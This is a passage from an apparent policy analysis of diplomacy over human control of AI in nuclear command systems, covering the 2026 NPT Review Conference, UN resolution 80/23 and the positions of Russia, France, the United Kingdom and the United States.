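Other reports do not rule out more objectors. Elbahtimy expected the deletion to ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name any. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. They link Russia to two other deletions, on North Korea and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, but do not discuss the one on human control.

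By the end of the third week, the Arms Control Association had reported objections by named governments to paragraphs on nuclear testing, no first use, nuclear sharing and many other subjects. On AI, the only states it reported on wanted the text to go further. It predicted that Viet would have to remove paragraph 59, on no first use, but did not predict this for paragraph 60. This suggests that either the objection to paragraph 60 came in the final week or observers did not yet think it seriously threatened the paragraph.

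On 18 May, in that final week, Viet took delegations through Rev.2 paragraph by paragraph in open session. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the afternoon, records Russia's delegate proposing a change to a paragraph on irreversibility, verifiability and transparency. He or she proposed deleting the reference to Article VI, the treaty's disarmament article, and read out a replacement. A transcript of the exchange on human control would show whether anyone else spoke against the wording, but it could not prove that Russia was alone, because Viet also consulted delegations in private.

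There is fairly good evidence that Russia objected. The claim that no other state did rests on one sentence by a well-informed author. It is plausible, because the other four nuclear-weapon states had already made their own statements on human control and the draft went little further. But three of those four had voted against resolution 80/23 a few months earlier, so they may not have welcomed the draft's paragraph on human control.

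Russia had also said, in its paper for the conference, that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". *Messages from Moscow*, which quotes the paper, calls this encouraging and says its author had not seen Russia make the statement before. Russia's reported complaint that the shared wording was unnecessary is compatible with this statement, because a government can describe its own practice and still refuse to let a conference prescribe it.

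Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. That could be true of Russia, but they give no evidence of such a plan, and their account names no other nuclear-armed state as an objector.

### Why one objection could be enough

Under the consensus rule, any party can veto the final document but not an individual paragraph, so a state that objects to a paragraph has to threaten, at least implicitly, to veto the whole document. The president must then judge whether the threat is real. If it is, keeping the paragraph means losing the document, however many of the 130 or so delegations present support the paragraph.

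Viet had reason to take Russia seriously. The previous review conference ended without agreement after Russia objected to the final document over paragraph 34, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022), which reported on the closing day. Flatoff and Kimball attribute the objection to references to the Russian occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant.

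Supporters of human control could also have threatened to refuse any document without the paragraph, but there is no report that they did. After the conference, the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) complained that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and the nuclear-weapon states too little. A president who needs to cut something will tend to choose a paragraph whose supporters would accept its removal.

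A single objection was not always enough to remove wording from the draft. The United States tried to remove wording that supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, but most parties insisted on keeping it, and it stayed in the final draft. France said it could not accept a reference to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but a factual mention of that treaty also stayed. Both treaties had large, organised groups of states behind them, and the test ban had appeared in earlier agreed NPT documents, whereas the wording on human control had less organised support and less precedent.

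Viet also cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, and from 19 preambular paragraphs to 7, between Rev.2 and Rev.3. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that the search for consensus forced Viet to drop paragraphs on important but hotly contested issues. Washington benefited when he removed references to New START, the expired US–Russian treaty on strategic arms, and Moscow benefited when he removed a paragraph on nuclear facilities in Ukraine.

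Rev.3 also weakened the other measures to reduce nuclear risks. Rev.2 had urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on steps to prevent nuclear war, including low alert levels and agreements to exchange data. Rev.3 only called on them to "explore voluntary measures". A requirement to maintain human control "at all times" would have been one of the firmest commitments left in that part of the text, so it might have been cut even without a Russian objection. But it would have required less change from the five governments than most of the other items, since each already claimed to keep humans in control. Russia's objection therefore remains the better explanation for why this sentence was dropped.

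In return, Rev.3 offered non-nuclear states sessions they had wanted for years, in which the parties would discuss each nuclear-weapon state's national report at every review conference, with questions sent in advance. By CRP.4, the paragraph on human control was gone and Viet had also weakened this possible compensation for its supporters, limiting the sessions to the next review cycle and moving them to a "private plenary".

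### The collapse over Iran

The dispute that ended the conference began on its first morning. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that the United States objected to Iran's election as a vice-president. It reportedly considered demanding a vote, which could have derailed the meeting before it started. Other delegations persuaded it not to, and the United States and several others dissociated themselves from the election without blocking it. US and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and again in 2026, and the two sides argued about these attacks and Iran's nuclear programme for the next four weeks.

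By the last day, the argument had narrowed to paragraph 15 of CRP.4, the only paragraph Viet had left in brackets as unsettled. It ended, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage on the attacks against its facilities.

Viet withheld the draft rather than put it to the conference and make one of the two governments reject it in public. Rauf reports that the idea came from China. Viet told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so no state had blocked it. He acknowledged difficulties with more than one section, but called the language on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure.

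None of these accounts lists the missing human-control paragraph among the reasons the conference failed to adopt a final document. At most, the omission contributed indirectly. Elbahtimy found that the weakened draft had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed. The United States said afterwards that it had been ready to join a consensus on the last draft, and Russia regretted that Viet had not submitted it for adoption. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute that afternoon, the parties might well have adopted a final document that did not mention human control of nuclear weapons. Their next preparatory meeting is in Vienna in 2028, and the next review conference is in New York in 2031.

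## Why do France, the United Kingdom and the United States make the pledge but oppose the UN resolution?

Published accounts of the 2026 NPT conference name only Russia as an objector to the wording on human control. Seven months earlier, on 31 October 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that voted against L.56, the draft that became resolution 80/23, in the UN First Committee. All three have promised human control of their own nuclear weapons. In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), submitted by France, they gave only one reason, that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated the 2022 pledge to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use.

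A government can make the pledge and oppose the resolution without contradicting itself, because the resolution covers all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the pledge covers only critical actions. But the three governments did not make that argument, and the reason they gave explains some of their votes on the text better than others. They probably also did not want a regular General Assembly debate on their command systems, led by states that want to abolish nuclear weapons. Since January 2025, the United States has had a further objection because it rejects any UN role in governing AI.

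### How the three governments came to make the pledge

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, supported the idea before any of the three governments adopted it. In January 2021 it recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and with China. Its proposed sentence was launch-decision wording because it covered only the authorisation of nuclear use.

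The earliest commitment the association lists from any of the three governments is in the United Kingdom's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. The strategy promised to maintain "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, and strongly encouraged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. "Political control" most naturally means the authority of elected leaders over the weapons, so the promise specifies who gives the orders more clearly than who checks the data behind them. It also does not rule out AI in the systems themselves.

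France, the United Kingdom and the United States followed with their joint working paper on 29 July. Their pledge went further than the US commission had suggested, because it included both actions that inform a decision and actions that execute it. They described the pledge as "consistent with long-standing policy", presenting it as existing practice rather than a new restraint.

The three governments also had a diplomatic purpose in making the pledge. They began the paper by reaffirming a January 2022 statement by the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They then accused Russia, which had since invaded Ukraine, of reckless nuclear actions. In a joint ministerial statement that the UK government published in August 2022, they repeated the accusation and presented the paper as an account of responsible practice. The pledge thus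 helped them distinguish their conduct from Russia's, although they did not claim in the paper that Russia had delegated any nuclear decision to a machine.

The United States put a version of the pledge into its Nuclear Posture Review that October. The association lists no separate French commitment, but France cited the 2022 pledge in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

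The wording has varied since 2022, mostly in American texts:

| Date | Text | Human role | What the role covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control" | British nuclear weapons, at all times |
| July 2022 | Joint NPT working paper | "human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
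| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin and end nuclear use |
| February 2023 | First version of the US Political Declaration | "human control and involvement" | The same actions as in the working paper, for all states |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act | "positive human actions" | Execution of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
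| 2026 | US national report to the NPT conference | A human "in the loop", "in all cases" | Informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |

### The lost clause of the Political Declaration

The United States tried to make the pledge a rule for every country when it launched its Political Declaration on military AI on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The declaration's nuclear clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeated the pledge almost word for word after the opening "States should".

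The clause allowed a state to use AI throughout its nuclear command and control system, as long as people kept control of the critical actions and took part in them. The DefenseScoop headline *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstated the clause by presenting it as an attempt to keep AI out of that system.

By November, the declaration no longer included the clause. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as posted by Japan's foreign ministry, still refers to the use of AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", but that phrase concerns military operations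 in general.

A limited search found no official explanation for the change. CNAS (2024), a Washington defence think tank, wrote that the nuclear norms "were removed from the original version" and urged the United States to push for consensus on them. This suggests that other governments had not agreed on the clause and that the United States dropped it to attract more endorsements, but CNAS names no government that objected.

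The phrase "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" may be one difficulty. A government that considers any use of nuclear weapons unacceptable may not want to sign a text that treats such use as another state's sovereign choice. The Seoul Blueprint attaches a proviso about a world free of nuclear weapons to the same sentence, which is consistent with this guess.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint, and in 2022 they had listed the pledge among measures that the NPT review conference could endorse. A general objection to mentioning human control in international texts therefore cannot explain their later vote against the UN resolution. In both cases, however, the wording was their own, and no forum could adopt stronger wording in their name without their agreement.

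### The stated reason for the vote

The complaint about AI's benefits has some basis in the resolution. Of the nine paragraphs in the preamble, two describe dangers from AI and one describes opportunities, all related to disarmament. The UN General Assembly mentions that AI could improve verification, irreversibility, transparency and accountability, but it mentions no benefits to the command system. Software that recognised a false alarm sooner, for example, could give a leader more time to decide, but the Assembly refers only to the danger that AI will shorten that time.

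The three governments did not say which benefits they had in mind. The United States had named several four days earlier in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). It expected AI to reduce unintentional harm in war by giving commanders better situational awareness, and to increase confidence in arms control agreements. The resolution acknowledges a benefit similar to the one for arms control, but not the one for commanders.

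France and the United Kingdom can also point to their position on resolution 80/58, the general text on military AI, which they neither opposed nor abstained on. The Assembly urges states in that text to address both the "opportunities and challenges" of the technology, while the title of resolution 80/23 mentions only "possible risks". A government that cared about balance could reasonably have accepted 80/58 and objected to 80/23.

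Their votes on individual paragraphs of 80/23 are harder to explain in this way. All three governments voted against the preambular paragraph on AI's technical flaws, as one would expect if they thought the text too negative. But they also voted against the paragraph on the 2026 agenda, which has almost nothing to do with the balance between benefits and risks. Another year of debate would even have given them a chance to describe the benefits they thought were missing.

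The resolution also leaves those benefits available, since it does not prohibit AI in nuclear command systems. The three governments could have made the same complaint and abstained, as their NATO allies did. A missing paragraph about benefits is a rather weak reason to vote against a text whose main demand resembles their own pledge. They may well have meant the complaint sincerely, but it was probably not their only objection.

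### Reasons the three governments did not give

Analysts mostly attribute the votes to the general position of nuclear-armed states. RSIS linked them to concerns about regulating those states' use of nuclear weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Neither account is based on a statement by the three governments about their motives. The explanations below are also inferences from the resolution's text, the votes and what the three governments said about other drafts.

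**The resolution covers more of NC3 than the pledge does.** Under the 2022 pledge, a government can treat some parts of NC3 as not critical and automate them as it likes. These might include software that schedules maintenance or blocks intrusions into a communications network. Software that blocks intrusions sometimes has to act before a person can approve. The resolution requires human control and oversight of the whole system, so a government would have to show that a person was at least supervising such software. "Oversight" might be loose enough to let software act without prior approval, but a cautious defence ministry would not want to rely on that reading.

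The scope argument is plausible, but the record contains little direct evidence that scope was the three governments' main problem. They did not mention it in their explanation, and the committee held no separate vote on the demand in operative paragraph 1. Their silence may have been tactical, because a recorded vote against a paragraph on human control would have embarrassed governments that had promised it.

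The call to publish doctrine seems at first sight consistent with commitments that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made. In the 2022 working paper, they committed themselves to "transparency of nuclear policy, doctrine, and budgeting" and encouraged other states to do the same. All three had also already published a promise of human control.

The difficulty may lie in the word "operationalizing", because a government would have to say what people must do and at which stages. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that there was no known agreed US guidance, and no agreed metrics, for assessing where AI might enter NC3. Participants at the meeting that informed the report also found no shared understanding of what the political statements on human control meant in practice. If the same was true inside the US government, Washington would have found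 it much harder to publish a method than a principle. Comparable evidence about British and French practice is lacking.

The evidence that the three governments objected to the follow-up is better, because all of them voted directly against the agenda item. The United States also gave reasons for disliking repeated debates. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025), a national statement from the same day, did not discuss L.56 and referred delegations to the joint explanation. But it asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years, so that the committee would not hold "the same contentious votes every year". A new nuclear text that returned after one year would conflict with that request. The statement added that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

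France and the United Kingdom did not join that request in the joint explanation. They also accepted resolution 80/58, which created three days of talks in Geneva, so they had no general objection to more UN discussion of military AI. They seem instead to have resisted a separate debate about nuclear command, probably because they have no veto in the Assembly, where they could expect to face stronger versions of the same demand and be outvoted each time.

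All six states that first submitted L.56 are parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the three governments reject. In their joint explanation, the three criticised four other drafts for referring to that treaty. They also said that several disarmament resolutions misrepresented the balance of obligations in the NPT and ignored what some nuclear-weapon states had already done. They added that those texts concealed one nuclear-weapon state's build-up and another's threats, evidently meaning China and Russia.

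These complaints apply only partly to L.56. The draft does not mention the ban treaty, and its call for more declarations of human control resembles the one in the 2022 British strategy. The three governments had also already accepted the Assembly's point that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, when they stated in the working paper that it "does not replace disarmament obligations".

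Draft resolution L.56 makes human control an interim measure. It uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times, and in the first line of the preamble the Assembly calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. The three governments share the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but they favour an "incremental, verifiable approach" that preserves stability. They made their 2022 pledge as part of an argument for responsible deterrence, whereas the sponsors of L.56 used similar words to argue against relying on deterrence at all.

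The three also objected that day to how another draft, L.55, described nuclear decision-making. Its sponsors had linked extended deterrence, the protection of allies with nuclear weapons, to "hastening nuclear decision-making", which the three said "does not reflect reality". L.56 contains a similar warning, about AI that shortens the time for a response. The three states may have been unwilling to let the Assembly characterise how they make nuclear decisions, whatever the wording.

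The best-supported of these explanations is that the three governments did not want a recurring debate, because it matches a recorded vote. Distrust of the sponsors' aims fits what the governments said about related drafts. The call to publish doctrine looks like the weakest objection in itself, although the underlying demand for working rules could have mattered to officials.

### The United States after January 2025

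Under President Biden, the United States treated international texts on military AI as useful. It launched the Political Declaration, endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, agreed with China on a sentence about the nuclear launch decision, and voted in 2024 for the first general UN resolution on military AI. The Trump administration reversed much of this but did not withdraw the nuclear pledge.

The United States stated its policy most clearly in the First Committee on 27 October 2025, four days before the vote on L.56. It said that attempts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive" and conflicted with the president's policy of rejecting "centralized control and global governance". It also said that AI governance had to respect national sovereignty, and that the United States would work with other countries to encourage innovation while resisting restrictions it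 considered unnecessary.

The United States then voted against the general resolution that it had supported a year earlier. According to the Arms Control Association, the US delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes a longer version, in which the delegation also warned of control over American "warfighters". The delegation also claimed that trying to determine AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

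That is a strong charge against a resolution that mainly led to an informal exchange of views. The charge also wasn't about who wrote the text, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which introduced it, are both US allies. The United States would very probably have opposed L.56 on the same grounds even if L.56 had praised AI's benefits at length.

France and the United Kingdom did not share this objection, which may be why it is missing from the joint explanation, since a joint statement can use only reasons that all three governments accept. The complaint about AI's benefits suited a US administration that wanted to accelerate the technology, and it did not commit France or the United Kingdom to the view that the UN should stay out of the subject. This is an inference from the differences between the statements, as none of the governments has described how they drafted the joint one.

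The United States and its allies were still divided in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and objected to ceding authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

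Klare reports that the United States also stayed away from the Geneva talks on military AI in June. Unlike France and the United Kingdom, it did not endorse the REAIM text from A Coruña. REAIM is voluntary and outside the UN, so the administration's reluctance seems to extend beyond that organisation.

In the First Committee debate of October 2026, the United States again questioned the forum, saying that the UN was not the right setting to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik, a Senegalese news site. The European Union, of which France is a member, insisted in the same debate on keeping human control over military AI. The reported US remark was about very advanced AI in military use generally, so it does not show whether the US view of resolution 80/23 had changed. Supporters of international rules were looking ahead to the next REAIM summit, in Nairobi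 in April 2027.

### What remains of the American pledge

The Trump administration has kept the commitment. It joined in restating the 2022 pledge in October 2025. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case, both in informing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use and in carrying them out.

The 2026 sentence differs slightly from the one in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which placed a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision. The new sentence drops the quoted phrase and adds "in all cases". This could make the promise broader, because a government can no longer exclude an action by calling it non-critical. It could also make the promise narrower, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, while the 2022 sentence required a person for each critical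 action. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 sentence as a reaffirmation of existing policy, which is the more natural reading because the sentence still covers both "informing" and "executing".

The US decision to repeat the pledge carries some weight because the administration was evidently willing to drop other commitments in the same working paper, which it had inherited from its predecessor. In 2022 the United States joined France and the United Kingdom in committing to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. In October 2025 it was the only state to vote against a resolution on that treaty, explaining that it was not seeking ratification and could not support calls for entry into force. The working paper also promoted UN expert work on verifying disarmament, but in 2025 the United States voted against a new expert group on the subject, citing the cost.

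Congress has also put a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A "positive" action is one a person must take for the process to continue, so merely not objecting would not be enough.

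The statute's principle protects the stage after the president's decision, when people authenticate an order and carry it out, but not the warnings and advice that the president receives beforehand. The national report of 2026 therefore covers more than the statute does. However, a later president could change the wording of a national report without anyone's approval, while repealing the section would require Congress. The statute still leaves officials considerable discretion, because Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the principle and did not list the actions that people must perform.

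### The charge of inconsistency

The vote made supporters of resolution 80/23 doubt the value of the pledge. Bjertén and Varella, writing for a publication that monitors the First Committee from a disarmament perspective, called the resolution an important step and said the votes of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger". They did not accuse France, the United Kingdom or the United States of breaking the 2022 pledge, but they implied that a government that intends to keep humans in control should be able to vote for a text that demands it.

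Arms Control Today's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that agreeing to keep launch decisions with humans can hide a larger problem, because AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in their information. If so, a promise is useful only if it covers the systems that produce that information. The 2022 pledge partly covers them through the word "informing", but each government decides privately which actions are critical, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge covers the software that worries them.

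The three governments answered the charge of bad faith in advance, saying in their joint explanation that they would not support an unbalanced text and that their own commitment stood. This defence is adequate, because a vote against a resolution does not cancel a promise, and all three have repeated or cited theirs since 2022. Nothing in the public record shows that any of them has handed a nuclear decision to AI.

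The reply explains less well what they would accept. On L.50, another draft that day, about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South-East Asia, they supported the aim, identified the new language they could not accept and offered to continue working with the region's governments. On L.56 they suggested no alternative wording and offered no further talks. They may have done so privately with the sponsors, but their public position gives other states little guidance on how to revise the text.

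A sponsor could learn more about these states' reasons by submitting a draft resolution that repeated the 2022 pledge exactly and gave a fuller account of AI's benefits. France and the United Kingdom would then have no stated reason to vote against it. If they still opposed it, that would suggest they object to the Assembly discussing the subject at all. The United States might well vote against it anyway, since in 2025 it opposed a general resolution that mentioned AI's opportunities and made no demands about nuclear command.

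## Why does Russia refuse shared wording on human control?

Russia opposed L.56, the draft that became resolution 80/23, for different reasons than France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its delegate told the First Committee that the draft was premature, that states had not agreed what "human control" means, and that the subject was mainly a matter for countries with nuclear weapons. He did not complain that the text neglected the benefits of AI. Russia also voted against the general resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and reportedly blocked the paragraph on human control at the 2026 NPT conference.

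Russia says that people control its own nuclear weapons, so opposition to the principle doesn't explain its votes well. It seems to object more to other states setting the rule, especially where it has no veto and while its relations with the West are bad. Its argument that the terms are unclear has some force against resolution 80/23, whose wording covers the whole system, but very little against a sentence that reserves only the launch decision to humans.

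### Russia's account of its own practice

Russia described its practice in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. In the translation that *Messages from Moscow* reproduces, Russia first says that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons under its Military Doctrine and nuclear policy. It then promises "decisive human involvement and judgment" and strict control by the highest military and political leaders. Russia calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress.

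The sentence about the president comes close to wording on human control of launch decisions, but it mainly establishes who in the government has the authority and rules out a machine only by implication. The claim about human involvement is broader, since "the field of nuclear weapons" could include early warning, planning and custody. But "decisive" involvement is a weaker promise than the 2022 pledge of human control and involvement in all critical actions. If software filtered warning data without supervision and the president then weighed the result, Russia could still say that human judgement had been decisive.

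The passage doesn't mention AI. It also describes Russian policy in a report that Russia wrote alone, so Russia could revise it without consulting anyone. Even so, Russia could accept the China–US sentence from Lima without changing its stated policy.

### The votes and the explanation of vote

In November 2024, Russia voted against a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, as it had the year before. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), it also voted separately against ten of the resolution's paragraphs and abstained on every other paragraph put to a vote. Given this record, Russia's vote against resolution 80/23, the nuclear text, is by itself weak evidence of its views on nuclear wording.

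Russia's delegate explained its opposition on 30 October 2025, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*. He said it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability, the balance that gives nuclear powers no incentive to strike first. He said states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in talks on these issues because they are "extremely sensitive". He also accused the draft's sponsors of prejudging complex discussions on military AI, in which states still lacked a common definition of AI or of human control. Without one, he argued, any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. He urged other delegations to join Russia in voting against the draft.

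The complaint about prejudging other talks is fairly weak. Mexico had told the same meeting that the draft proposed no new mechanism or process, and a demand about nuclear command does not decide what states should do about autonomous drones. But the demand could set a precedent, so a government that wants no new rules on military AI has reason to resist the first one, even if it already follows that rule.

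The missing definition of AI matters less than Russia suggested. The resolution's central demand also covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems without AI, so states can apply it before they agree on what AI is. A definition would help with the request for published policies, which concerns systems that contain AI. A more serious gap is that the resolution does not specify how much human control is enough. Russia could reasonably worry that others would read the requirement strictly and accuse it of a breach.

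### The argument that the terms have no legal meaning

Russia objected to this vocabulary in a submission under resolution 79/239, in which the Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI. Russia almost certainly wrote the submission in 2025, although the Arms Control Association gives it the resolution's date of December 2024. In the submission, Russia calls human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, but rejects several phrases that other states have promoted, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement". It argues that these categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion.

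Russia argues that international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, already applies fully to weapons with AI and places its duties on people. An official who assigns a mission to such a weapon and orders its use is responsible for the result, and should have the knowledge and skills to judge whether using it is feasible. Russia therefore sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and says governments should address concerns by applying the existing law in good faith.

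That position is coherent for conventional weapons, where a commander can be tried for an unlawful attack and the army can change its procedures. It works less well for nuclear weapons. If a false alarm leads to a launch, identifying the responsible officer afterwards does not help the victims, so the rules have to work before the order is given. The submission does not discuss nuclear weapons, so applying its arguments to them is an inference, though Russia made a similar complaint about undefined terms in its explanation of vote on L.56.

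The international texts in dispute (the Lima statement, the 2022 pledge, the Seoul Blueprint and the operative demand in resolution 80/23) also don't use the phrase Russia dislikes most, "meaningful" human control. The pledge and the Blueprint do use "involvement", which is close to another phrase on Russia's list, but Russia itself used "involvement" and "judgment" in its national report. Translation may partly explain the overlap, although the Arms Control Association's separate machine translation has the same two nouns.

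Russia also does not always insist on legal terms in political declarations. At the NPT conference, Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, took credit for initiating the five powers' statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought. That principle is no more technically precise than "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but Belousov called on all five governments to remain committed to it.

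### Would a definition satisfy Russia?

An agreed definition would remove one objection, but Russia has made it hard to write. In the submission it asks for a working definition of weapons with AI that:

- describes the types of weapons and important aspects of their use;
- allows for future technology as well as what exists now;
- makes sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists alike;
- cannot be read as limiting technological progress or peaceful research;
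- does not rely on the weapons' functions alone.

Russia also wants the definition to avoid dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones. Each of these requirements is defensible, but together they give an unwilling government many grounds to reject a proposed definition as inadequate, particularly in a body that decides by consensus.

Russia treats agreed terms as a condition for discussing limits, but agreeing on terms would not commit it to accept any limits. In a working paper for the Geneva talks of June 2026, Russia (2026) argues that discussing restrictions would be premature until states have a consensual "basic language". It also calls restrictions that impede legitimate innovation unacceptable, and it wants governments to decide for themselves how to maintain human control.

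Wording on launch decisions needs much less preparation. States can say that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons without defining AI, and Russia has already said that its president makes that decision. The word "control" still leaves room for dispute, but Russia could avoid most of it by proposing its own sentence about the president as the common text. It does not do so in any of the statements described here.

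### Letting each state choose its means of control

Russia's working paper and its earlier submission give nearly the same list of ways to maintain human control. A state can make a system more reliable or limit its targets and how long, how widely and on what scale it operates. It can also arrange for people to intervene and switch the system off, test it in real conditions, and allow only trained people to operate it. The list also includes control over production and disposal. Vorontsov (2025) told the First Committee in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that direct control should not be the only option.

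Part of this has a good engineering case, because thorough testing and a narrow task may provide more real control than an operator who approves every alert without understanding it. But the list sets no minimum. A government could test the early-warning filter from the earlier example, train its staff, limit the filter to one kind of sensor and claim human control by Russia's standards, even if nobody ever looked at the discarded signals. That claim would be doubtful under the critical-actions wording.

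The submission also says that weapons with AI should allow intervention by "a human operator or the upper-level control system". The upper-level system might be a command post with people in it, but read literally, the wording could allow one machine to supervise another. The sentence concerns military equipment in general, and Russia's later claim about decisive human judgement in nuclear matters seems to rule out the literal reading for nuclear weapons.

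The submission also says that giving priority to AI in "gathering and processing information" for military decisions is a way to reduce risk. Russia evidently regards this as safer than letting AI control weapons, so it is likely to find the word "informing" in the 2022 pledge unwelcome. This is the clearest substantive difference between the Russian position and the critical-actions wording, although Russia has not given it as a reason for opposing that wording.

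Resolution 80/23 leaves governments wide freedom over their methods, so Russia's insistence on national discretion is not a strong reason to vote against it. That insistence is also in tension with its complaint about varied interpretations, because agreeing on one precise meaning of human control would leave each state less freedom to choose its own. Russia could reconcile the two positions by agreeing on what control has to achieve and leaving the methods open. It does say that human control is a promising subject for expert talks.

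### The forums Russia prefers

Russia wants governments to discuss military AI mainly in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members, and the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Both bodies decide by consensus. Russia defends this rule as a way to protect every state's interests, but the rule also allows Russia to veto any result.

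| Forum | Russia's view | Difficulty for a text on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Governmental Experts | "Optimal platform" for military AI, with a new mandate after 2026 | The convention concerns conventional weapons |
| UN Disarmament Commission | "Ideally suited" to a UN dialogue on military AI | Includes all the non-nuclear states, while Russia wants nuclear AI discussed primarily among states with the weapons |
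| Conference on Disarmament | Opposed, because a new item would aggravate its deadlock | Russia does not want military AI on its agenda |
| New UN working group | Opposed, citing duplication of effort and the UN's shortage of money | Would need a mandate that Russia opposes |
| REAIM summits | "Destructive" | Russia refuses to use their outcomes as a basis for further work |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Russia wants talks among states with nuclear weapons | Russia will not pursue risk reduction through this group at present |

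The table shows no obvious forum for a text on nuclear command. Russia says that states with nuclear weapons should lead the discussion, but according to *Messages from Moscow*, its national report makes clear that it will not engage in risk-reduction measures through the five-power group. The Disarmament Commission might still take up the subject, and Russia has not said it would refuse. But if Russia wanted an agreement on human control, it would probably have suggested a forum by now.

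Russia's behaviour gives some support to its claim that it wants inclusive talks. In *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, a Russian-language speech to the Disarmament Commission in April, Vorontsov (2026) announced that Russia would attend the Geneva exchange in June even though it had voted against resolution 80/58, which created the exchange. But Vorontsov wanted participants to concentrate on how to organise future discussion and avoid questions of substance, so Russia's attendance did not mean it had become willing to negotiate.

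Russia also says in the June paper that future topics should come from documents that all states support. Under that standard, Russia can disqualify a text by voting against it. It gives resolution 79/239 as an example of a document that "a number of countries" opposed or kept their distance from. Only North Korea had joined Russia in voting against that resolution in the First Committee.

### Russia and the REAIM summits

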